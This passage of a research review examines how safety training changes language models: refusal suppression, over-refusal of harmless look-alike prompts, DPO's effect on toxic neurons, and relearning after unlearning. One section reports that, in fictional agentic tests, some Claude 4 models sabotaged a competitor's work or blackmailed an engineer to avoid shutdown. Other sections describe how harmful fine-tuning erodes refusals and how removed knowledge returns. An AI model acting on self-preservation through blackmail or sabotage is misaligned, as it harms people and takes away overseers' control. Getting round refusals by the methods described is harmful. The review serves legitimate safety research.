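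The shift towards compliance also occurred when the harmful training answers began with "I". A boost to one opening word can't explain this, so training must have changed something shared by different ways of complying. However, the score is a difference between two logits, and it would fall by the same amount whether the logit for "Sure" rose or the logit for "I" dropped.

The totals that Tian and colleagues measured also can't show, on their own, whether refusals were suppressed or only lost probability to competing responses. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probability of a refusal opening fell from 0.86 to 0.05. Suppose the model had originally opened with a clarifying question with probability 0.04. If that fell to 0.0023, it shrank by the same factor as the refusals, and competition from answers would explain both falls. If it stayed at about 0.04, refusals would have become about 17 times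 rarer relative to clarifying questions, which would be evidence of suppression.

### When refusals spread to harmless requests

Training on refusals can have the opposite side effect, over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the models also rejected more than 20% of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

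The probability of refusing can rise before any refusal appears in the output. As Qwen2.5-1.5B trained, this probability rose for all three prompts tested: a harmful request, a harmless look-alike and a request to describe how a hurricane forms. For the hurricane request, it reached about 10% in the early and middle stages.

These values may be too high. Lu and colleagues summed the probabilities of refusal phrases on a list that includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". Any reply that starts with the longer phrase also starts with the shorter one, so the sum counts it twice. This double counting is less likely to explain the rise, because they used the same list throughout.

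Lu and colleagues explain the spillover with Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which a training step on one prompt affects another in proportion to how similar the two are for the network. In a sample of 25 prompts of each kind, harmful prompts and their look-alikes were highly similar at the start, and ordinary safety training hardly changed this. Learning to refuse a harmful prompt therefore also made the model more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

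To test this, the team added an earlier stage of training that pushed the internal features of the two kinds of prompt apart. On one set of look-alikes, the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34% to 71%, while its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. However, a language model rated the answers from the version with the extra stage better than those from the ordinary safety-trained version in only 45.8% of comparisons. Adding look-alikes with proper answers to the safety data instead raised the share answered to only 53%.

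The experiment supports the explanation but doesn't isolate similarity as the cause, because the extra stage also used labels marking which prompts were harmful. Results from Tian and colleagues complicate the explanation further. After harmful tuning without a defence, their models refused far fewer harmful requests, but they refused 59% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, up from 4.3% before tuning. If refusals of the two kinds of prompt always rose and fell together, that share should have fallen. The cause of the increase isn't clear.

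### Answer formats that displace refusals

The tuned Qwen models reply with a single letter, and an answer format like this might displace refusals even without any change to the network. Epifantsev and colleagues studied this with 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, which they also rewrote as open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused some of the open questions most of the time but almost never refused their multiple-choice versions. It got those versions right about as often as the questions it never refused.

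The instruction to reply with only a letter had the largest effect. For questions that the model usually refused in open form and answered correctly in multiple-choice form, the instruction cut the probability of the refusal token from about 0.5 to 0.05 and raised that of the correct letter to about 0.75. Without that instruction, a sentence introducing the question as multiple choice left the probability of the refusal token between 0.34 and 0.52.

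Since no training took place, the model still had whatever it needed to refuse. The refusal token's probability fell tenfold, and competition from the four letters could account for a drop of that size. For example, if the letters' total probability rose from 0.30 to 0.93, the probability of everything else would fall tenfold, from 0.70 to 0.07.

The team also looked for competition between the answer letters and the refusal token by switching off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. Competition from the letters had therefore suppressed the refusal to some extent, but most of it didn't return, and in Qwen3-8B the refusal token stayed near zero.

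Given these findings, a multiple-choice safety test can also show only that a model knows the correct answer, not whether it would refuse the same question in conversation.

### Which safety answers survive later tuning

If stock openings make refusals vulnerable, more varied safety answers might last longer. Zhang and colleagues first compared how models learn different kinds of answers to harmful prompts. A model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence. Within roughly 100 training steps, it reproduced either one almost perfectly, even in response to harmful prompts it had never seen. It had learned to attach a particular string to a broad kind of request, whether or not the string was relevant.

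The proposed alternative, NEST, trains models on safe answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request and suggest something else. A base model already assigns such answers fairly high probability. At the start of training, they produced an output-layer gradient about an eighth as large as a fixed refusal did, so they required a much smaller change.

The team then tuned the safety-trained models further on harmless data. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses to a standard set of dangerous requests for three safety training datasets.

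| Safety data | Type of safety answer | After safety training | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Hard refusal | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| Do Not Answer | Original answer | 46.5 | 63.8 |
| Do Not Answer | NEST answer | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| SorryBench | Hard refusal | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| SorryBench | Original answer | 18.3 | 73.2 |
| SorryBench | NEST answer | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | Hard refusal | 41.9 | 79.8 |
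| BeaverTails | Original answer | 37.7 | 68.7 |
| BeaverTails | NEST answer | 35.1 | 60.6 |

NEST answers gave the lowest rate of harmful responses at both stages, but they already had part of their final lead before the further tuning. The share of safe responses that remained is a fairer measure of survival. On the three collections, models kept 58%, 33% and 61% of their safe responses with NEST answers, 50%, 18% and 35% with hard refusals, and 68%, 33% and 50% with the original answers. The original answers therefore lasted longer than NEST answers on the first collection and about as long on the second. Explanations tailored to the request help, but most models still gave harmful responses to well over half of the dangerous requests after harmless tuning.

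Tian and colleagues tested a defence that works during the new tuning instead of before it. It adds two terms to the loss, both computed on eight harmful prompts that the developer chooses. One term keeps the first token's probabilities close to those of the original model, and the other trains the model to write a complete refusal. The next table shows the average share of harmful code requests that the five models fulfilled.

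| Training | Requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% |
| Harmful tuning, no defence | 95.1% |
| With the first-token term only | 71.9% |
| With the first-token term and the first word of the refusal | 61.7% |
| With the complete refusal only | 43.3% |
| With both full terms | 23.1% |

Keeping the original opening probabilities was not enough, which fits the finding that many replies began as refusals and then turned harmful. Training on the rest of the refusal made a larger difference. With both terms, the models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than before any tuning, so the defence must have taught new refusals as well as protecting old ones. It used a single stock refusal, which was the least durable kind of answer in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Their safety training ended before the new tuning began, whereas this defence repeated the refusal at every step. The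 refusals might therefore be just as fragile in a later round of tuning without the defence.

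## Whether toxic and harmful output is removed, blocked or outcompeted inside the network

When a safety-trained model refuses a dangerous request, the harmful answer almost disappears from samples. The network may have lost the ability to write that answer, it may still have the ability but no longer use it, or the refusal may just have become much more likely. Several studies have tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing models' weights and internal activity before and after tuning.

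### How to measure what a neuron does

Much of this work concerns the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers and contain thousands of neurons each. Every neuron has a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, which it adds to the model's internal state. Its activation, a single number that depends on the text, determines how much of the vector it adds and with which sign:

layer output = m(1) × v(1) + m(2) × v(2) + … + m(n) × v(n)

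Here m is a neuron's activation and v is its value vector. A token w's logit is the final internal state multiplied by the token's vector, e(w), so a neuron directly adds m × (e(w) · v) to it. Ranking the vocabulary by e(w) · v shows which tokens the neuron promotes when it is active, without running the model on any text. This ranking leaves out indirect effects, since later layers also process what the neuron adds.

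Suppose a value vector scores 2 for a swear word and −0.5 for a harmless word. At an activation of 1.5, the neuron adds 3 to the swear word's logit and subtracts 0.75 from the harmless word's, which multiplies the odds of the swear word relative to the harmless one by about 43. If tuning lowers the activation to 0.1, that factor drops to about 1.3, although the vector hasn't changed.

Activation patching tests whether a change in a neuron's activation helps cause the drop in toxicity after fine-tuning. A researcher records the neuron's activation in the tuned model, sets the same neuron to that value in the original model, and generates text with the original model. If the text is less toxic than it was without the patch, the change in that neuron accounts for part of the drop.

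### Less toxicity from almost the same weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the value vectors of GPT-2 medium, a small early model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's last-layer activity, with 94% accuracy. The classifier's weights form a direction in the model's internal space that represents toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors most similar to this direction. The examples they list promote swear words, insults or sexual terms. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final internal state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text.

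The team then used DPO, which makes rejected answers less likely and preferred ones more likely, to train the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but all the model's weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original versions, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Tiny changes in many earlier neurons added up to a shift in the model's internal state, which made the toxic neurons activate less strongly.

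Most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had moved in the opposite direction to this shift. But most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, and in GPT-2 an inactive neuron has a slightly negative activation. Multiplying a value vector by that negative activation reverses the vector's change, so the change contributes to the shift.

Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses GPT-2's ability to produce toxic text rather than removing it, and their examples of the model's predictions fit this. Before DPO, the most likely word after "Holy" was a swear word, and "cow" came third. After DPO, "cow" came first and the swear word fourth, below the milder "crap". In two other examples, the same swear word dropped from first to third, and in one of them it stayed above "crap". These ranks don't show whether training suppressed the swear word, since boosted words may have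 overtaken it.

### Where the rest of the reduction comes from

Lower activation in the toxic neurons explained only a small part of the drop in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. In each original model, they then took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the toxicity direction and set each one's activation to its average after DPO.

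| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | Original with toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

A stricter definition, which counted only neurons that clearly promote toxic words, left 3 to 59 neurons per model. They accounted for 0.4% to 19.7% of the reduction.

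Yang and colleagues trace the rest to small changes in activation across all the feed-forward layers. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points in the toxic direction. Either factor can be negative, so the contribution can fall in four ways.

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Activation falls |
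| Towards toxicity | Negative | Activation becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Activation rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Activation rises towards zero |

The earlier account covers only neurons in the top row. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell were split about evenly among the four groups. In GPT-2, 90% of such neurons had negative activations before DPO. Across the models, 52% to 58% of all neurons changed in ways that reduced toxicity and the rest changed in ways that increased it, so the net reduction was the difference between two large opposing totals.

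Patching all four groups at once reproduced about 85% of DPO's toxicity reduction in Llama-3.1-8B and 94% in Gemma-2-2B. In the other two models, it lowered toxicity more than DPO had. These results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the four groups contain more than half of the feed-forward neurons and the team chose them because they moved against toxicity.

The percentages also depend on the order of patching. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the groups one after another removed 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of the reduction, although the groups had contributed about equally by the direct measure. A neuron group that has little effect when patched alone may therefore have more effect when patched with others.

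Much of the first account still holds. In all four models, the value vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, the toxic vectors are still there, and the effect comes from many small changes spread across the network. But the claim that DPO works mainly by turning down a few toxic neurons is wrong.

This evidence suggests that DPO didn't remove the machinery for toxic text. It probably did suppress toxic words, in the sense that their probabilities fell by a larger proportion than those of other words that became less likely. The words closest to the toxicity direction are mostly toxic, so moving the internal state away from that direction lowers their logits relative to those of most other words. But neither team compared the proportional falls, which would be needed to confirm the suppression.

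### What happens to knowledge, truthfulness and refusal

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal changes behind a wider range of behaviour. It compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained only by SFT and the fully tuned release, and makes much the same comparison for Mistral-7B.

Researchers located factual knowledge using pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They copied the internal state at one layer and one token from the true statement into the model's processing of the false one, then measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the knowledge affects the answer. In the Llama models, the correlation between the base model's map and a tuned model's map was between 0.979 and 0.998,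 both after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and after full tuning. The Mistral results were similar except in one test, where the SFT model called most false statements true and this method couldn't locate the knowledge.

These maps are coarse. The team averaged them over many statements, set the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels. Even where the correlation was high, individual positions could differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

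Tuning can also change how a model represents a fact without changing where it stores the fact. When the team copied internal states between models, the base model's states nearly always worked in the tuned models, but the tuned models' states often failed in the base model. Tuning had therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

For truthfulness, Du and colleagues subtracted a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones, which gives a direction that separates the two. The directions from the base and tuned models were very similar. When a classifier built from the base Llama's direction was used to judge statements in the tuned models, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of a classifier built from the tuned models' own directions.

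Refusal was different, in that the base model's direction had very little in common with those of the tuned models. The researchers built these directions in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, and tested whether each could make a model refuse harmless requests. The fully tuned Llama refused all of them when its own direction was applied, but only 8% with the base model's direction. The SFT version refused 85% with the base model's direction, so it differed less from the base model.

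The base model's direction may not represent refusal well. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with 99% after SFT and 98% after full tuning, so the difference between its activity on harmful and harmless requests may reflect the subject of the request more than a decision to refuse. Even within one model, refusals given for different reasons correspond to distinct directions with a shared core, as Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

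### A new competitor or a lower score for harmful answers

If tuning mostly keeps existing knowledge and builds a new way to refuse, the refusal may compete with the harmful answer. Competition alone can greatly reduce that answer's probability. Suppose that, for one harmful request, the probability of refusing rises from 0.21 to 0.99, matching the averages for Llama-3.1-8B. The total probability of all other responses then falls from 0.79 to 0.01. A harmful answer that started at 0.40 would fall to about 0.005, even if it kept the same share of that total.

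A model can keep the features behind a harmful answer and still almost never give that answer. But preserved features aren't evidence that the answer was merely outcompeted, because the toxic value vectors in the DPO studies also remained after training that directly penalized toxic text.

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared methods that penalise the harmful answer with methods that don't. They trained small models on artificial instructions that combine an operation with an object. Whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". The desired answer to every unsafe instruction was the same token, representing a refusal. One set of models learned this by SFT alone, another by DPO and a third by unlearning, which combines SFT on the desired answer with a penalty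 on the unsafe one.

SFT, DPO and unlearning all made small changes to the weights that acted mainly on unsafe instructions. The changed layers added a component to the internal state that the original layers could hardly produce, and the model's activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed two separate clusters. The published Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models showed similar clusters. In the small models, the separation was weaker after SFT than after DPO or unlearning.

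SFT seems to train a refusal that outcompetes the harmful output, since it can redirect unsafe instructions to the refusal token without training on an unsafe answer. However, the SFT loss also lowers the probability of whatever the model would otherwise have written. Zhang and colleagues compared fixed refusals with safe answers tailored to the request, and measured the gradient that different training answers produce in the output layer of Llama-3-8B. For the same four harmful prompts, a fixed refusal and an unrelated fixed sentence produced gradients of nearly the same size (58.6 and 54.4), with a cosine similarity of 0.30 between them.

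The overlap probably arises because training on either answer pushes down the same tokens, the ones the model would otherwise have chosen. SFT on refusals can therefore directly lower a harmful answer's logits as well as raise the refusal's, but mainly on prompts where the harmful answer was already likely.

### Why results for DPO can't simply be applied to SFT

Neither of the two studies of toxic neurons tested SFT. Lee and colleagues suspect that its internal effects may differ from those of DPO. DPO keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, which may be why its changes are small and spread out. Ordinary SFT has no such restraint and could make larger changes in fewer places. The experiments on artificial instructions suggest that SFT and DPO produce the same kind of change on unsafe inputs, but those experiments used a much simpler task.

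The choice of data can matter more than the choice of method. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), SFT on toxic prompts raised a model's toxicity from 0.22 to 0.38, as expected when the training text is itself toxic, while DPO lowered it to between 0.11 and 0.15. With more general training data, the gap can nearly disappear. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested versions of Olmo-1B on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and found average toxicity of 28.0 out of 100 after SFT and 29.7 after DPO.

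*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that a model complied with harmful requests more often after DPO than after the SFT stage before it. It also identified training samples that lead a model to comply. Penalizing rejected answers makes harmful text rarer only if the rejected answers are harmful.

### Direct scores of harmful completions

The most direct test would compare how much log-probability fixed harmful and harmless completions of the same prompts lose during safety SFT.

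Published tests of this kind are scarce, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. Most researchers instead count refusals or harmful responses in samples. Zhang and colleagues did compute probabilities, but only for the answers that replaced the harmful ones. They used the original Mistral-7B to score responses from safety-trained versions of the model. Perplexity was 30.0 for the version trained on fixed refusals and 2.8 for the version trained on tailored answers. These figures measure how unusual the new responses were for the original model, but they don't measure how much the probability of the harmful ones fell.

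*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest published measurement. It compares the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained Llama models in harmful contexts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions was about 1.8 at the start of a response and about 0.5 later on. The tokens that the base model favoured most strongly relative to the tuned one were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not explicitly harmful ones.

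Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that safety training shifts a model's general style and doesn't only suppress harmful words. That is plausible, but a list of the most frequent tokens would probably look like this either way. A comma is a possible next token in almost every context, while a word such as the name of a chemical is possible in very few, so it can't reach the top of the list however strongly it is suppressed. The main comparison also used a tuned model from Llama 3 but a base model from Llama 3.1. The tuned model had been through more than SFT, so the results can't isolate the effect of SFT.

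*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a reason why the difference is concentrated at the start. Once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are easy to predict, so SFT and DPO produce only small updates there. For example, a base model may give the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, but give "can't" 0.9 after "I'm sorry, but I". The size of the SFT gradient on a target token's logit is one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.99 for the first word and 0.1 for "can't".

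If training changed only the opening of an answer, the probability of each harmful answer would fall by the same factor as the probability of its opening. For example, if refusals reduced the probability of a harmful opening from 0.40 to 0.005, the whole answer would become 80 times less likely, and competition at a single position would be enough to explain the drop.

Other training can change the later tokens too. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The tuned model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general prompts. High divergence shows that the predictions changed, but not which tokens became less likely. The tuned model might reason differently without having lowered the probability of harmful text more than that of other text.

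### How far safety training carries over to new situations

Where direct scores are missing, researchers can check whether unwanted behaviour returns in situations that the training didn't cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional tests in which an AI system runs tasks by itself. Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models sabotaged a competitor's work in these tests, or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether later training had encouraged this, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without the tools that the models used in the tests.

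Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about AI systems that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when they gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Safety training seems to have attached good behaviour partly to a particular character, while the model could still predict what a less well-behaved one would do.

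The team used supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of the AI system behaving well in situations like those in the tests, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. But training on situations so similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

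Training worked better with examples in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and does not face one itself. About 3 million tokens of this advice had the same effect on the tests as roughly 85 million tokens of the closely matched examples, and it also improved the audit results. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document that describes how it should behave.

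The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. After training on a large set of both, followed by general conversation training, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and the training on them and the documents was ordinary text prediction with no rejected answers. Much of the reduction may therefore come from competition from good behaviour that the model had learned to predict. In smaller models, the benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

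These rates come from samples in a few scenarios, so they can't show whether the bad actions fell by more than their proportional share. The closely matched examples didn't improve the audits, which fits either a local boost to good behaviour or suppression that applied only in similar scenes. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they didn't test, and they don't fully understand why documents teach the constitution better than conversations do.

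Earlier training on documents can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents were about.

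## How much training brings a removed output back

Luo and colleagues tuned a bilingual model on English and found that it regained its French almost at once if the English tuning had been short, but not if it had been long. The amount of training needed to restore a lost output is therefore a clue to how much of what produced that output the network kept. Psychologists have used this measure, which they call "savings", since Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 work on human memory.

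### Why the measure needs a control

Fast relearning proves little on its own, because models can also learn new material quickly. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, half of which reached a probability of 0.9 within about four training steps. Recovering a forgotten fact of this kind in four steps would therefore not show that any of it had survived. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this objection to relearning tests that lack a reliable baseline.

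A ratio like the one *DETER* uses can measure how readily a removed output returns. It divides the training a treated model needs by the training needed by a control that never learned the material. The ratio is low if much of the support for the output survived, and above 1 if something makes the material harder for the treated model to learn than for the control. A ratio near 1 is ambiguous, because surviving support and an obstacle to learning could cancel out.

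The amount of training needed to bring back a removed output varies. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports that, after relearning from five examples, some unlearned models recovered sooner than models retrained without the removed data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, also found cases where an unlearned model recovered no better than a model that had never seen the images.

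### Three ways to keep medicine out of a model

*DETER* compares three treatments in models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, all trained from scratch on educational web pages. A classifier first ranked the pages by medical content.

- Filtering leaves the highest-ranked pages, which hold 20% of all tokens, out of pretraining. In a labelled sample, this removed 99% of the medical pages, but more than half of the pages removed were not medical.
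- Suppression during pretraining starts with the same filtering. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model also takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages, which makes their text less likely. This adds about 2% to the computation.
- RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, changes a finished model, in this case the filtered one. It disrupts the network's internal activity on medical text and tries to preserve it on other text.

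RMU minimises a loss of the form

L = ‖h(medical) − r‖² + α × ‖h(other) − h₀(other)‖²

where h is the activity in a middle layer, h₀ is the activity before unlearning, r is a fixed random vector and α sets how strongly to protect other text.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on biomedical papers from PubMed. They counted the tokens each model needed to match an untreated model, trained on all the web pages, at predicting unseen PubMed text. For each model, they used the learning rate that reached that level fastest.

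| Parameters | Filtering, million tokens | RMU, million tokens | Suppression, million tokens | Suppression relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 |

The amount of training needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, even though the largest received gentler ascent steps. RMU took about as much training to undo as filtering at every size. In the largest model, undoing suppression took nearly fourteen times as much training as undoing RMU.

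All these amounts are small. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the largest filtered model needed two or three steps, the RMU model about one more, and the suppressed model about 51, or 2.09 million tokens. Larger models were also pretrained on more text, and the number of tokens needed to undo suppression fell from about 0.017% of the pretraining total to 0.010% as model size increased. The team pretrained each model only once, so chance differences between runs could affect this trend.

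The filtered model isn't a perfect control either, since some medical content remained in the pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, developed a finer method that hides individual medical tokens. In *DETER*, the largest model trained this way needed 0.23 million PubMed tokens to bring the removed output back. Compared with that control, undoing suppression took about nine times as many tokens, and undoing RMU took about two-thirds as many.

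### What the PubMed test leaves out

Before fine-tuning, the largest filtered model's loss on PubMed was only 0.21 above the untreated model's, so it gave the typical token a probability about 19% lower. A few steps of fine-tuning could close this gap by teaching the model how biomedical papers are written, without teaching it much medicine.

The token counts measure how fast a model learns to predict medical papers, which isn't the same as recovering medical knowledge. Before fine-tuning, the 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was 1.37 higher than the untreated model's. When its PubMed loss matched the untreated model's, the gap on medical questions was 1.54. The suppressed model's gap fell from 5.33 to 2.32, so it was still worse on medical questions than the filtered model when the two predicted PubMed text equally well.

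The treatments also affected other subjects. The table shows how much they raised the largest models' losses on correct answers, compared with the untreated model, before any PubMed training.

| Treatment | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Filtering alone lowered the typical probability of a token in a correct biology answer by about 36%, and suppression by about 45%. RMU harmed biology performance more than suppression did, but its effect was still much easier to undo.

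### Why suppressed text can be harder to learn than unseen text

The suppressed and filtered models were trained on the same ordinary pages, yet the largest suppressed model needed twenty times as much PubMed training as its filtered counterpart. It may have needed more because it started with a higher PubMed loss. Gradient ascent keeps lowering a token's probability even when it's already low. By the end of pretraining, the largest suppressed model's PubMed loss was 8.04 above the untreated model's, which makes the typical token about 3,100 times less likely.

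Starting distance can't fully explain how quickly a model recovers, because the RMU model started with a loss 4.05 above the untreated model's and recovered almost as fast as the filtered one. A comparison of two suppressed models with 113 million parameters gives even clearer evidence. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and the team either shared these between pretraining and suppression or kept them separate. The PubMed loss rose by 10.99 with shared averages and by only 0.47 with separate ones, yet undoing the suppression took 1.62 and 1.66 times as much training, respectively, as undoing filtering. Nearly all the extra loss in the shared version disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. An output can therefore become far less likely and still take little training to restore.

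*DETER* leaves the cause of slow relearning to future work, but it suggests why the effects of suppression depend on when it starts. Early in pretraining, the features behind medical predictions may not yet be distinct from those behind other subjects, so training against medical text would damage features they share. The next table compares suppression from the beginning of pretraining with suppression that starts 60% of the way through, with the same number of ascent steps and a similar loss on general text.

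| Parameters | Relative cost, early start | Relative cost, late start | Added biology loss, early start | Added biology loss, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.67 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.78 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | 16.01 | 0.70 | 1.02 |

Suppression that started late was harder to undo than suppression that started early at all three model sizes. This is evidence against damage to shared features being the main reason for slow relearning, because an early start should do more of that damage. A late start also raised the biology loss more at all three sizes, though it should have raised it less under this explanation. The results for general subjects fit the explanation better. On those subjects, a late start did slightly less damage than an early one in the smallest model and slightly more in the other two, as expected if larger models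 separate their features sooner.

### Whether unlearning deletes information

The *DETER* results for RMU can't show whether unlearning deletes knowledge, because the filtered models had learned little medicine to begin with. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to a model that had learned biology from Wikipedia. The model returned to its original biology loss after training on 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, about seven times as much. Much of its biology knowledge had therefore probably survived RMU.

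Larger models show a similar gap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered sensitive biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining on the subject, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining, though they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it. Token counts aren't comparable between studies, because they depend on the retraining text and on each study's threshold for recovery.

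Deeb and Roger avoid counting steps by testing facts that the retraining leaves out. They took sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened shouldn't teach a model when another did, so any held-out facts that come back were probably still in the weights. For knowledge from pretraining, retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the model had on the held-out facts before unlearning. Guessing accounts for part of that figure, since the questions were multiple choice.

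A model can also retain an ability that its output probabilities don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until its probabilities almost matched. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same probabilities learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The proportional fall depends only on output probabilities, so it could not have distinguished these models.

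Unlearning can be more thorough with the right settings. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 models trained to forget facts about fictional authors. In 85% of them, the forgotten names were more accessible in the middle layers than in a control model that had never learned about those authors. Models in which the names were more accessible recovered the forgotten facts in fewer training steps, but the measure couldn't predict which individual facts would return.

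In a smaller comparison, the team retrained models on facts about some authors and tested them on facts about others. With one unlearning method, 80% of the tested facts came back in models with shallow deletion, but only 2.5% did in models with deep deletion. The models with deep deletion also scored higher on general ability, so general damage doesn't explain the difference. However, these models had learned about the authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more durable in tests on such facts than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

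As Song and colleagues trained models harder directly against the internal measure, the measured access fell, but the share of facts that came back after retraining rose from 28% to 39%. The models had learned to lower the measure while retaining the facts.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that unlearning rarely caused permanent loss of only the targeted material. Brief retraining on the forgotten text usually restored most of the lost accuracy. But they define recovery relative to the original model, not one that never saw the text, so some of the recovery may have been new learning.

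### What relearning can show about ordinary fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning usually isn't meant to delete anything, and it changes outputs faster than the features behind them. Luo and colleagues suggest that when a model's lost abilities return easily, its outputs have changed but the features behind them have not yet. If so, many outputs that disappear during a short tuning run should return with little training.

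Zhou tested this with matched controls, using invented facts that each linked a name to an answer, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". Zhou trained some copies of the model on the correct link, others on the same name and answer in separate sentences, and a third group on a wrong answer. Zhou then trained all the copies on about 3,000 new facts, without repeating or penalizing the old ones.

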